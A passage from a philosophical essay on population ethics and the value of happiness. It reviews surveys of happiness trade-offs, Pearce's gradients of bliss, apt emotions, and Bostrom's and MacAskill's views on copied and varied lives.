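About three-fifths of the answers favoured the life with more happiness, in this broad sense. Health was the main exception. In Britain, only 31 per cent chose a satisfying life in poor health over an unsatisfying one in good health, but 77 per cent chose satisfaction over career success, and 61 to 66 per cent chose it over income, family or education. Participants were more willing to give up these things for daily happiness than for a sense that life was worthwhile. This is some evidence that people value feeling good as well as approving of their lives.

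More people chose the happier life when the descriptions were longer. In one pair, Michael is healthy but grumpy and rates his happiness at 4 out of 10, while Justin has a painful chronic disease but is cheerful and rates his at 8. In the longer stories about health, between 46 and 56 per cent of Americans preferred the happier life, depending on the kind of happiness and the wording of the question, compared with between 36 and 43 per cent for the short descriptions. Perhaps people who read only that someone is ill and happy find it hard to believe that the person is happy. A separate group rated nearly all the longer stories as credible, but the researchers accept that participants may still have assumed that good health would lead to happiness later.

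Each participant compared five pairs of lives, and each pair weighed happiness against a different good. People who cared only about happiness would have chosen the happier life every time. Even in the longer stories about daily happiness, only about 25 per cent of British participants and 30 per cent of Americans did so. Adler and colleagues conclude that a large majority have no overriding preference for happiness.

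The researchers also asked people which life was better, as well as which they would choose. People were only one or two percentage points more likely to call the happier life better than to choose it. This makes it less likely that people chose health or family out of selfishness or weakness while judging happiness more valuable.

Choices also depend on what people already have. In a later survey of 4,000 people in the same two countries, *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) found that happier people were more likely to choose happy lives and healthier people to choose healthy ones. People may understand the value of what they have better than outsiders do, or they may just be used to it. Either way, the percentages can't be a fixed measure of how much happiness is worth. A population engineered to be very happy might choose even more happiness.

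Other research is mixed on whether people try to maximise their own happiness. A 2017 paper by Adler and colleagues describes a study in which Fleurbaey and Schwandt asked Americans to think of feasible changes that would improve their own wellbeing scores. The main result suggests that about 90 per cent of people do try to maximise their wellbeing. The paper also describes a study that found conflicts between choice and happiness in a real decision. American medical graduates ranked the hospital programmes where they wanted to train, and the rankings helped to decide where they went. Features such as prestige and stress had very different weights in these rankings than in the graduates' predictions of how happy they would be.

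### Happy, meaningful and interesting lives

The trade-off surveys asked about fairly ordinary goods, such as a job or a degree. The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi asked instead about whole kinds of life. Along with happy and meaningful lives, he and his colleagues study the *psychologically rich life*, which *A psychologically rich life* (2022) describes as full of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. These experiences need not be pleasant or meaningful. A refugee who has lived in five countries, for example, might have a psychologically rich but often unhappy life.

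Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked people in nine countries whether they ideally wanted a happy, meaningful or psychologically rich life. Scientific American reports that when people had to pick one, 49.7 to 69.9 per cent chose the happy life, depending on the country, and 14.2 to 38.5 per cent chose the meaningful life. The rich life came last, and Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life* reports that 6.7 to 16.8 per cent chose it in countries that included Norway, Japan, India and Angola.

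A happy life was the most popular choice, but roughly 30 to 50 per cent of people in each country wanted something else. A pluralist can also object to making people pick only one. The Psychologist reports that when participants could choose from a list of features instead, their ideal lives combined elements of all three. That combination is closer to the varied future, which is meant to be both happy and interesting.

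The rich life is relevant to the dispute because the bliss future has no new experiences that could change anyone's perspective. If people want novelty for its own sake, as Yudkowsky thinks, then at least some of them would find that future lacking, however pleasant it was. But a person might choose a rich life because she expects to enjoy it more than a comfortable one, or because she fears boredom, and a hedonist could accept both reasons. To rule them out, researchers would have to tell participants that the happy life was never boring and contained more pleasure than the rich one.

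### How much happiness makes up for suffering

All these surveys concern one person's life, but a maximalist also needs to add up lives. To study how people do this, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments in which 5,776 participants evaluated imaginary populations that differed in size and happiness. In the 2021 version of the paper, they report that participants gave more weight to suffering than to happiness, and on average thought it took more happy people than unhappy ones for the happiness to outweigh the suffering.

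The difference was not large. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* calls it a weak asymmetry, although the Center is an advocacy group that would presumably welcome a strong one. So the average participant didn't agree with the pessimists who think no amount of pleasure could make up for an hour of torture, though a minority may have. The experiments also don't test that claim directly, because people who read that someone is unhappy probably don't imagine the worst torture.

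Caviola and colleagues also found that people were more sensitive to suffering than to happiness. If this means that adding happy people affects their judgments less than adding miserable ones, then each added happy life counts for less, as it does on views that cap value. But people have trouble imagining large numbers, so someone who reacts the same way to a billion happy lives and a trillion may not believe on reflection that the extra lives hardly matter.

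In one experiment, 157 participants judged whether adding a person with a neutral level of happiness would make the world better or worse. On a scale where 4 meant no change, their average answer was 4.23, a slight improvement. On the total view, such a life adds no value. Some participants may have pictured a mildly pleasant life, as people tend to when they think of an average day. Others may have thought that a new person is worth having apart from her happiness, as Frick's view of humanity would lead us to expect.

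The researchers don't claim that these judgments are correct. In the comments on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the project, one of them says the project mainly aimed to describe what people think, and warns against simply accepting people's intuitive reactions. Someone who had never thought about population ethics might well change her mind after seeing what her answers implied.

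### What a direct test would ask

These surveys give maximalists good evidence that happiness matters a great deal to people. Most participants preferred it to money, education or a successful career. But most people put something else ahead of happiness at least once, and few wanted a life of nothing but happiness, which is roughly what a pluralist would expect. The evidence for the other preserving claims is much weaker. Nobody asked participants whether to keep an old city or replace it with a happier one, and the only sign that people think there is a point at which they have enough is that so many would choose to die eventually.

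A survey about the dispute itself could start with the two futures. Researchers would describe the bliss future and the varied future, say that both used the same resources, and tell participants that the bliss future contained k times as much happiness. They would then raise k until each participant switched from the varied future to the bliss future. Suppose the varied future contains an amount of happiness h, and a participant thinks its other goods are worth g on the same scale. If she simply adds them up, she prefers the varied future as long as

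h + g > kh

or, in other words, g > (k − 1)h. Someone who switches between k = 100 and k = 1,000 therefore thinks the other goods are worth between 99 and 999 times as much as the varied future's happiness. That would make her a firm pluralist by ordinary standards. But if Shulman is right about how efficient hedonium would be, the real k might be far above 1,000, and she would end up on the maximalist's side.

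Some participants might never switch. They may think that happiness has a ceiling, or that no amount of it could replace friendship and knowledge. To tell these views apart, researchers could describe a universe in which a billion galaxies are full of happy people with rich lives and one is empty, then ask whether filling the last one would be much better. Someone who thinks value has a ceiling would say that it hardly matters, while someone who thinks friendship is irreplaceable could still want another galaxy full of friends.

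Participants should answer as outsiders who won't live in either future, since otherwise they may be choosing a life for themselves. The survey should also ask for reasons, in case people who reject the bliss future are imagining being bored. Repeating the questions after participants have read the best arguments on each side would help, because a considered answer is better evidence than a first reaction.

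Two more questions, modelled on Sass's cathedral and theme park, would test value conservatism. Half the participants could read about an existing civilisation with old cities and traditions, and decide whether to let a somewhat happier one replace it, painlessly and after its last members had died naturally. The other half would read about an empty planet and decide which of the same two civilisations to start there. If Cohen was right about how people value existing things, the first group should choose the less happy civilisation more often than the second group does.

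## What the best distribution of emotions might be

An *emotional distribution* gives the share of all experience at each level of feeling, from worst to best. It shows how feelings are spread over a life, unlike a single score for ideal happiness, such as the 70 to 80 that surveys found.

Suppose the levels run from −10, the worst agony, to 10, the best that anyone feels today, with 0 for feelings that are neither good nor bad. One woman's life might look like this:

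| Level of feeling | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of her experience | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

Her average level is

(0.1 × −5) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.6 × 5) + (0.1 × 10) = 3.5

and the total for her life is 3.5 times the amount of experience in it.

One can pool the experience of many beings in the same way. If a million people had lives like hers, their joint distribution would have the same four percentages. But a million people could also have that joint distribution if 100,000 of them spent their whole lives at −5 and nobody else ever felt bad. Anyone who cares how suffering is divided among individuals therefore needs to see the separate lives as well as the joint figures.

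Hours may be the wrong unit for measuring each emotion's share. In *Experience size*, Trammell (2024) argues that two equally intense pleasures or pains can differ in size. He draws analogies with visual fields and with bodily sensations, such as an ache through a whole leg, which seems bigger than an equally sharp ache in one toe. If he is right, an hour in a large mind could count for more than an hour in a small one, just as a large population can have more total welfare than a small one whose members feel the same.

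### What "best" could mean

A maximalist will say that the best distribution is whichever gives the highest total from the resources available. The Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth tried to work this out mathematically. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he represented each sentient being by a curve on which each extra unit of resources adds pleasure, but less than the one before. If everyone had the same curve, equal shares would produce the most pleasure. But Edgeworth thought that species and individuals differ in their capacity for pleasure, and he used this to justify giving them unequal weight, against John Stuart Mill's call for equality. The highest total might therefore leave some beings with very little. Someone who wants the best distribution for each life would object to that, even if giving those beings more lowered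 the total.

Other people care mainly about the bottom of the scale. Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, describes two kinds of life that are barely worth living. In one, the ecstasies make the agonies just worth enduring. The other is painless but drab, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes". The first life might be spent half at 10 and half at −9.8, and the second entirely at 0.1. Both average 0.1, so a maximalist has no preference between them, while anyone who wants the least suffering will choose the second.

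Some would go further and give the worst pains absolute priority over milder ones. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* objects with a series like the earlier one from a hangnail to torture, but with more pains at each step as they get milder. One headache of 100,000 units of pain seems less bad than five of 99,999 units, which seem less bad than 25 of 99,998, and so on down to ordinary headaches of 100 units each. Because the number of headaches is multiplied by five at each step, the final number is almost 70,000 digits long. Nobody can picture that many headaches, so if it feels absurd to call them worse than the single terrible one, that feeling is weak evidence that they aren't.

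The best distribution might instead be the one in which feelings suit what they are about, so that people fear real dangers and grieve for real losses. The percentages alone can't show whether feelings are suitable, because the woman's 10 per cent at −5 could be grief for her sister or irritation at traffic.

### Constant bliss

If only total happiness matters, and a being could feel 10 out of 10 all the time, then every hour it spends at 5 is a waste. This is the argument for keeping everyone permanently at the peak. But the pleasure might fade, or people might not notice it without some pain for comparison.

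A rat with electrodes in its reward circuits will press a lever to stimulate them for days on end, neglecting food, sleep and sex. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, points out in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that the rat needs no low to appreciate the high, and doesn't seem to get bored or build up a tolerance. Pressing the lever shows that the rat wants more stimulation, but not necessarily that it enjoys it. Still, the experiments make it hard to insist that every brain must tire of constant reward.

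Pearce calls a life like this a legitimate choice but doesn't recommend it. His main objection, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, is that intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad events. A man who felt equally wonderful whether or not his house was on fire would have no reason to leave it. Pearce also expects natural selection to work against beings who are constantly ecstatic. A maximalist can reply that blissful minds don't need to be intelligent if machines that feel nothing protect them from dangers like fire. Those machines would, however, use resources that could otherwise go toward bliss.

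Pearce also suggests that almost everyone finds uniform bliss unappealing because they think their self would not survive it. He answers that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or makes them lose their sense of identity. But they expect to get that sense back afterwards. The worry about losing oneself is a reason not to turn existing people into hedonium, but not a reason against making hedonium on an empty planet, since the new minds would have no earlier self to lose.

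### Bliss that varies with events

Pearce recommends *gradients of bliss*, in which people's feelings would still rise and fall with events but never drop below zero. Adding 30 to every level in the woman's table, for example, would put her worst hours at 25, her best at 40, and her average at 33.5. The gaps between levels would stay the same, so she could still tell a good day from a bad one, but even her bad days would be far better than the best day anyone has now. In BLTC's *Utopian Neuroscience*, a talk on objections to the plan, Pearce notes that someone who prefers Beethoven to Brahms could keep that preference.

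People tend to return to their usual mood after good or bad events, which psychologists call the *hedonic treadmill*. Pearce wants to raise the mood they return to, first with drugs and later with gene therapy. He cites patients at an American tuberculosis sanatorium in the early 1950s who took the drug iproniazid. After a few weeks many of them became exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed, and the effect didn't wear off as it does with most recreational drugs. Pearce also mentions people who are in unusually high spirits all their lives without being manic. These cases suggest that a person's usual mood can rise somewhat without wrecking their judgment, but they are very thin evidence for his tentative prediction that future beings will enjoy feelings billions of times richer than ours.

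The most practical objection is that people learn from pain. Rawlette's leprosy patients ignored painless signals, which seems to show that a signal has to feel bad before people act on it. But ignoring those signals didn't reduce their pleasure. On Pearce's plan, touching a hot stove would lower a woman's pleasure from 35 to 25, which would give her a strong reason to pull her hand away.

More generally, a creature choosing between two actions only needs to know which feels better. If r(a) is greater than r(b), then r(a) + 30 is greater than r(b) + 30, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change the choice. The exception is a choice about whether to feel anything at all. A hiker whose blisters put her at −5 would rather be asleep, but if engineers raised her to 25, she would rather keep walking, and they would have to give her some other reason to rest.

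Negative feelings may be useful for saving resources rather than for learning. Suppose every unit of feeling, good or bad, uses resources, and an engineer just wants a robot that gathers berries. It brings home 4, 5 or 9 berries equally often. Rewarding it with 4, 5 or 9 units of pleasure uses 18 units over three typical trips. If the engineer subtracts 5 from each reward, the robot feels −1, 0 or 4, which uses only 5 units, and it can still learn which trip went best. A maximalist wouldn't choose the second design, because pleasure is what she wants to produce.

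**Boredom.** People need some push to stop doing the same thing, but Pearce thinks it needn't be unpleasant. A mathematician could leave a finished proof because the next problem is even more fascinating, without ever finding the old one tedious. The bioethicist Richard Ashcroft suggests, in notes on the future of emotions, that people who find Paradise absurd or boring want utopias of "interesting things happening" rather than bliss. Gradients may satisfy these people too, because gradients can provide both as long as a person's interest still depends on what happens.

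Comfortable stagnation is harder to rule out. BLTC concedes that if everyone opted for serene, mystical happiness, civilisation might stop changing altogether. Pearce considers answering "so what?", but also suggests a more restless happiness that makes people curious and keen on novelty. He admits that this has its own pitfalls, since euphoria can turn into mania, which destroys critical judgment.

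A strict maximalist would object instead that the dips are a waste. If a mind can feel 40, an average of 33.5 loses 6.5 units for every unit of experience. Pearce defends the dips by arguing that, for the foreseeable future, only minds with gradients can think, act and look after the universe. This treats the gradients as a means to an end, so the defence fails if unfeeling machines could do the work. BLTC's *Population Ethics, Aggregate Welfare, and the Repugnant Conclusion* leaves the possibility open. It proposes filling the accessible universe with beings whose reward circuitry is radically enriched, "or maybe, ultimately" launching a wave of matter optimised for bliss.

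### A mix that keeps some sadness

Many people would not be satisfied with dips in happiness that never reach zero. They think a good life includes some real sadness, because hardship builds character and people who love others will sometimes grieve.

Pearce answers the point about hardship by repeating a joke about the writer Madame de Staël, who was said to throw her friends into the water for the pleasure of fishing them out. Courage is admirable when there are dangers, but that is no reason to create them. He also points out that depression often makes people give up, so happier people might be more determined. Engineers could even make kindness and hard study more enjoyable, so that people did more of both.

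On grief, he says that if he fell under a bus, he would want his friends to become less happy, because otherwise he would find it hard to think of them as friends. But he wouldn't want them to suffer on his account, and he thinks the most he could ask for is a drop in their wellbeing.

This seems right but incomplete. A dying man who loves his friends hopes they will be all right, but a man whose brother has just died may not want a pill that would leave him merely less ecstatic, even if he knows his brother would have wanted him to take it. Someone who drops from 35 to 25 is grieving if grief is just a fall in mood. But if grieving means feeling a death as something terrible, it is doubtful that a person can do it while feeling better than anyone alive today has ever felt.

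One compromise is to make sadness voluntary. Ashcroft mentions Michael Moorcock's trilogy *Dancers at the End of Time*, in which people take up different emotions as a matter of personal style. Voluntary sadness would give people plenty of emotional variety, but it wouldn't satisfy the bereaved brother, because he thinks his brother's death calls for grief and isn't looking for variety.

### Feelings that the world warrants

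Philosophers call an emotion *fitting*, or *apt*, when its object deserves it. Fear fits danger, and admiration fits excellence. On this view, a negative feeling can be right even if it does no good.

The best-known recent argument of this kind is in Srinivasan's *The Aptness of Anger*, which opens with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. The motion was that the American dream had come "at the expense of the American Negro". Buckley claimed to agree that black Americans had suffered terrible injustices, but told them to be practical and warned that anger would only make things worse. Srinivasan argues that their anger could still be apt even if he was right about its effects.

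According to Fakhoury's *Oppositional Anger* (2021), this account requires a person's own reason for being angry to match the fact that justifies the anger. A man who is angry about a racist law only because the protests against it made him late for work doesn't meet this requirement. When the reasons match, anger can be worthwhile in itself as a way of appreciating an injustice through feeling. Fakhoury thinks the requirement is mistaken, but also assumes that anger can be appropriate when it makes things worse.

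According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Foundations of Emotion*, the Stoics thought most emotions were mistaken judgments about what matters, and Seneca wanted people to destroy their anger, not just control it. A Stoic can accept that emotions ought to fit the world and still say that anger never does. Modern sceptics about anger object that it aims at payback, which does nothing to right a wrong. *Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* (2023) finds their arguments compelling but sets against them the thought that some people have "every right" to be angry, such as a woman who has lost most of her access to reproductive health care.

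A critic could grant her the right and still ask why she should use it, since she can recognise an injustice and fight it without hostility. A defender of anger will say that registering an injustice calmly is like knowing that a piece of music is beautiful but feeling nothing when it plays, which a pluralist will count as a real loss. A hedonist will say that if the feeling is painful and achieves nothing, she is better off without it, however accurate it is. It can be better not to feel an emotion even when it is apt, as with amusement at a truly funny joke whispered at a funeral. A defender of anger in the best future therefore has to claim that apt feeling has final value.

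Even that claim wouldn't guarantee sadness a place in the future, because fit governs how people should feel about what happens and doesn't require anything bad to happen. If nobody died or wronged anyone else, there would be nothing to grieve over or be angry about, and Pearce's gradients might fit such a world very well. Until then, the two views conflict, because gradients would cushion people against losses that deserve real grief. Constant bliss can't fit any world, because it isn't about anything.

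### Many mild pleasures or a few intense ones

The comparisons so far have assumed that every level of feeling takes the same resources to produce. In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) imagines self-replicating robots that spread from planet to planet and try to create as much welfare as possible. He argues that if each increase in intensity takes more resources than the last, the robots would do better to create many mediocre experiences than to make the experiences on each planet as intense as possible.

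An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an experience of intensity w uses 4 + w² units of energy. Running a mind at all takes 4 units, and producing the pleasure takes w².

| Intensity (w) | Cost (4 + w²) | Pleasure per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 104 | 0.10 |

Intensity per unit of energy is highest at w = 2. With 1,040 units of energy, the robots could make 10 experiences of intensity 10, for a total of 100, or 130 experiences of intensity 2, for a total of 260. Very weak experiences are also inefficient, because most of the energy goes to running the mind.

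The best intensity depends on the formula for the resources a mind uses. If running a mind took 100 units instead of 4, the best intensity would be 10. If the total were 4 + w, so that each extra unit of pleasure took the same amount of resources, pleasure per unit of resources would keep rising with intensity, and the robots should aim for the peak. Edgeworth's flattening curves imply that each further unit of pleasure takes more resources than the last, but he was thinking of living creatures, and engineers designing minds from scratch might do better. Knutsson's doubt about units of pleasure is also a problem, because without a way to say that one experience is exactly twice as intense as another, nobody can say whether doubling the intensity more than doubles the resources needed.

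Trammell adds that a time limit would generally raise the intensity. With unlimited time, the robots can always spend their next unit of energy on reaching another planet. If they have a deadline, each further planet comes later and leaves less time to use it, so at some point they gain more by improving the planets they already have. A shortage of room has the same effect. Suppose the robots in the example have 1,040 units of energy but space for only 10 experiences. Ten experiences of intensity 2 would use 80 units and leave the rest unused, so the robots should raise all 10 to intensity 10.

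If more intense happiness takes steeply more resources, and there is plenty of room and time, maximalists can't assume that hedonium would be ecstatic. On Trammell's argument, the most efficient future might consist of countless minds that are only comfortable, like Crisp's oyster. BLTC assumes instead that filling the universe with intensely happy beings would produce the highest total happiness, but it doesn't estimate the resources that such intensity would take.

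Nobody knows these costs, and the people who disagree about grief and anger may never persuade one another. But suppose that one distribution is best, that maximalists and their opponents all accept it, and that engineers know how to produce it. That distribution might be the woman's with 30 added to every level.

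## Why fixing the distribution does not settle the dispute

Suppose everyone accepts a distribution with 80 per cent of experience at level 8 and 20 per cent at level 2, which makes the average 6.8. Maximalists and their opponents now agree about how people should feel. They can still disagree about how much experience there should be, who should have it, what people's feelings are about, and whether one life is any different from the next, because the percentages don't settle any of these questions. A maximalist cares about the amount of experience, while people on the preserving side may care about any of the rest.

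### Five worlds with the same mix

Suppose each life contains one unit of experience, with the agreed mix of feelings. One world has a billion people, all different, with real friends and families. A second has a trillion such people. A third has a trillion exact copies of a single life. A fourth has a trillion different people who never find out that the husbands, children and friends they love are programs that feel nothing. The fifth already had inhabitants, but their moods didn't match the agreed mix, so planners painlessly killed them and replaced them with a trillion people whose moods did.

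| World | Average level | Total happiness |
|---|---|---|
| A billion different people | 6.8 | 6.8 billion |
| A trillion different people | 6.8 | 6.8 trillion |
| A trillion copies of one life | 6.8 | 6.8 trillion, if every copy counts |
| A trillion people with illusory families | 6.8 | 6.8 trillion |
| A trillion people who replaced others | 6.8 | 6.8 trillion, plus whatever the others felt before they died |

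People can accept the same percentages and still disagree about how much the number of people matters. On the total view, a world of a trillion people is a thousand times better than a world of a billion, while on the average view the two are equally good. If the value that numbers can add has a ceiling, the extra 999 billion people may add very little.

A hedonist has no objection in principle to the illusory families. If real husbands cause more trouble than programs, she has a reason to prefer the programs. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine because they want real friends will think this world is worse than one with real families.

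The fifth world is a slightly unfair test, because the people who died lost happiness they could have had. Two histories of one planet make a cleaner comparison. In one, a billion people live for 80 years each. In the other, a billion people die painlessly at 40, and a billion new people take their place and live for 40 years each. Both histories contain 80 billion years of experience, and every life has the agreed mix. Someone who looks only at totals has to call them equally good. Anyone who accepts Nebel's objection to replacing people will say that in the second history a billion people lost half their lives.

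### What the difference costs

A maximalist could agree to real families and full-length lives as long as they didn't reduce total happiness. The conflict becomes practical when those families and lives use resources that could have produced more happiness. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of resources. A life engineered to have the right feelings, without real friends or knowledge, uses 1 unit. A life with real friends and knowledge uses 4, perhaps because learning takes years and an astronomer needs an observatory.

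| Kind of life | Cost of each | Number of lives | Total happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 1 | 1,000 | 6,800 |
| With real friendship and knowledge | 4 | 250 | 1,700 |

The mix of emotions is the same in both cases. A maximalist thinks choosing the 250 lives wastes 5,100 units of happiness, three quarters of what the civilisation could have had. Many pluralists think the 1,000 lives are a sad use of the resources, because nobody living them knows anything or has a friend.

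A pluralist who simply adds up the goods will choose the 250 lives only if the friendship and knowledge in each are worth more than 20.4 units of value, or three times the happiness in that life. If she thinks they only double a life's value, she will still choose the 1,000 engineered lives. If each richer life required 100 units of resources, its friendship and knowledge would have to be worth more than 673.2 units of value.

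Nobody knows how much value a given amount of resources could produce. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that mass-produced digital minds could gain vast benefits from relatively few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to produce far more value per unit than almost any others, just as a few cities are far bigger than the rest. They say the most efficient arrangement might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a whole planet that lasts for an epoch.

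But real friends could need little more computing than imaginary ones. If a man can't feel deep love for his wife without a detailed model of her, a convincing imaginary wife may take nearly as much computing as a real one. A real wife would also be happy, so about the same computing would support two happy people instead of one.

### Whether a copied experience counts twice

The table's total of 6.8 trillion for the trillion copies of one life is correct only if every copy counts. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences ("Duplication") or share one ("Unification"). If Unification is true, the trillion copies contain only 6.8 units of happiness in total, less than two different people would have, and a maximalist who filled a galaxy with identical hedonium would have wasted nearly all of it.

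Bostrom defends Duplication. He points out that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain. Torturing a man would add no pain either, if an exact copy of his resulting brain state existed somewhere else. Bostrom thinks the universe may well be infinite, in which case random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did. Unification would then imply that nobody could ever cause a new pain or pleasure.

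He also argues that Unification would undermine science. Suppose the temperature of the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, nearly everyone who measures it will get 2.7, but a few people will get 3.1 by mistake. Your reading of 2.7 is evidence because readings of 2.7 are much more common if that is the true temperature. But if identical experiences merge into one, the experience of reading 3.1 is just as common as that of reading 2.7, and your reading is no longer evidence of the temperature. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has been in, and stop two minutes later.

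A blog post, *Unique Entity Ethics Solves the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021), argues for the opposite view, that a universe full of identical hedonium is worth exactly as much as one unit. It supports this with a thought experiment about a person running on a flat computer chip. An engineer makes the chip twice as thick, which surely doesn't create a second person. She then slides a layer of insulation through the middle, which leaves the flow of electrons unchanged, and moves the two halves apart. The post concludes that no new person exists.

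Bostrom had described almost the same steps with a copper wire and decided that adding the insulation turns one computer into two. Before the engineer adds it, a signal blocked in the top half can flow through the bottom half instead. Afterwards, each half would carry on regardless of what happened to the other. This helps to explain why the halves would become two people if they started to receive different inputs, as the post accepts they would. A defender of Unification can still say that the halves could become two people without being two already.

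If the insulation leaks, or a computer's unreliable parts give the right results partly by luck, there may be no exact point at which a second mind appears. Bostrom accepts that a machine might then produce 0.85 of a mind. Its experience would feel just like a whole mind's, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. So two worlds could have the same distribution and the same number of machines but different amounts of happiness, if the machines in one had less reliable parts.

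*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses a more sceptical view, "Ignore-Copies", on which the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and therefore can't matter. If that view is right, people may disagree about which worlds have the agreed distribution. Suppose a world has five experiences, four of them exact copies at level 8 and one at level 2. If every copy counts, 80 per cent of the experience is at level 8 and the average is 6.8. If the four copies count as one, 50 per cent is at level 8 and the average is 5. The trillion copies of one life avoid this problem because every part of the life has the same number of copies.

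### Whether variety adds value

Someone can accept that each copy has its own experience and still think that the trillionth copy adds very little. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines that you and everyone you know are living in one of 100 identical simulations. The organisation that runs them is short of money and can either shut down 99 of them or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving simulations is one either way, so a utilitarian who counts every copy should be indifferent. Dai would rather shut down the 99 and be certain of keeping one.

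Some readers replied that they preferred this option too, but only because they disliked risk. Another reader objected that people avoid risks with money because their last $100 is worth less to them than their first, so this explanation already assumes that later copies matter less. But people might also choose the safe option because they can't bear the thought of everything they know ending. One commenter removed this worry by supposing that someone else was safely running 50 more copies, and then found it more reasonable to be indifferent. This doesn't help decide between the views, because someone who thought extra copies were worthless would also be indifferent.

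A simpler case is one in which nobody dies. *Population ethics and the value of variety* compares ten equally happy people who are exactly alike with ten equally happy people who are all different. The second group seems more valuable to the writer, who expects many others to agree. Both groups have the same number of people and the same distribution of happiness, so anyone who agrees thinks that something besides the amount of happiness and its distribution matters.

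*The Saturation View* (2026), from the research group Forethought, offers a theory that would explain this preference. MacAskill wrote it after working on the idea with Christian Tarsney. The paper points out that almost all prominent views in population ethics accept a principle called Anonymity. Under this principle, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of lives, or other bearers of wellbeing, at each level of wellbeing. If Anonymity is true, a world in which everyone is different can't be better than an equally happy world of clones.

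MacAskill disagrees. He asks readers to imagine a moment of falling in love that is far more wonderful than anything people have felt so far. Another moment would take the same resources and be very slightly better, so a civilisation repeats that one almost endlessly, and the moment of falling in love never happens. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks most people want variety within a life for its own sake, and he argues that variety should then matter at least somewhat across lives. He adds that Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and that reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth.

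The comparison with *David* is weak support for variety, because people may value the original for its history, and a happy afternoon doesn't have a sculptor. An example of Roderick Chisholm's, which Carlson (2016) describes, avoids this problem by concerning experiences. Suppose it is better to look at a certain painting than to listen to a certain piece of music. If you are also going to look at another painting exactly like the first, it may be better to choose the music. Letting P stand for looking at either painting and M for the music,

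V(P) > V(M) but V(M and P) > V(P and P)

A hedonist will say that the second painting would give you less pleasure because you had just seen the first. But clones don't remember one another's experiences, and none of them is missing anything that the others have had. So wanting variety in one's own life doesn't by itself justify wanting it across a galaxy. MacAskill tries to connect the two by suggesting that, morally speaking, perhaps we are all living one life. A reader who doesn't already prefer the varied world will find this hard to accept.

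The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing a world of the happiest possible clones with a varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill answers that a principle strict enough to forbid this would also rule out any final value in nature, art or knowledge that benefits nobody. In any case, the objection doesn't apply when the two worlds have the same distribution of happiness, because nobody then has to be less happy for the sake of variety.

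On MacAskill's theory, each experience adds light to a small region of a landscape of possible experiences. The first few experiences in a region brighten it a lot, but later ones add less and less, and the brightness never passes a certain limit. For a rough version with invented numbers, suppose that a kind of life with total happiness x contributes

100x / (100 + x)

to the value of the world. One life at 6.8 contributes about 6.4, and two copies contribute about 12. As MacAskill says, "Two bliss-clones is a lot better than one!" But a thousand copies contribute only about 99, whereas 250 lives of completely different kinds contribute about 1,592.

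So if the engineered lives in the earlier example were all copies, someone who gave friendship and knowledge no weight would still choose the 250 richer lives. But the engineers could easily avoid this by making 1,000 different lives, which would contribute about 6,367 if each still used 1 unit. The value of variety is therefore a reason not to fill the future with copies, but not a reason to give anyone a real friend.

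MacAskill notes that if Unification is true and only exact copies are worthless, engineers could get nearly the full value of a new life by changing the shade of some object in the background. The best future would then be an enormous number of almost identical lives. His own theory gives slightly altered copies no more value than exact ones. *Replication Ethics* (2017) takes a similar position, because an artificial intelligence might otherwise find the human life that is easiest to emulate and run it everywhere. It also points out that if a finite number of examples could come close to representing every possible life, any large enough population must include two people whose lives are nearly the same.

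Giving lives less value when they are similar has uncomfortable results. In *The Value of a Life*, McGinn imagines two species of bird that evolved separately but became impossible to tell apart. He thinks the extinction of one would be less bad than the loss of a unique species, and that, similarly, the existence of people just like you can make your life less valuable. This is plausible for the birds, but a drowning woman loses just as much if she has a double on another planet.

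The same discount could apply to suffering, so that the millionth identical torture would add little to how bad a world was. Forethought admits that the theory's implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept. A reader of MacAskill's replies also raised a version of Bostrom's point about infinity. If an infinite universe already contains every kind of experience infinitely many times, nothing anyone does can make any region of the landscape brighter.

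The same reader suggested that people may dislike the world of clones for another reason. If good relationships require people who differ from one another, a galaxy filled with copies of one happy person would lack them. Engineers could instead fill it with copies of a whole improved Earth, whose inhabitants were all different and had real friends. The reader found this much less troubling. Anyone who agrees may have been objecting more to the clones' lack of good relationships than to the repetition.

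### Whether a better description would help

A hedonist who accepts the total view can say that, once the distribution is fixed, the value of each world is 6.8 times its amount of experience, and nothing else in the five descriptions matters. This position is consistent, but it assumes that illusions and replacement make no difference. Her opponents deny this, and accepting the distribution gives them no reason to change their minds.

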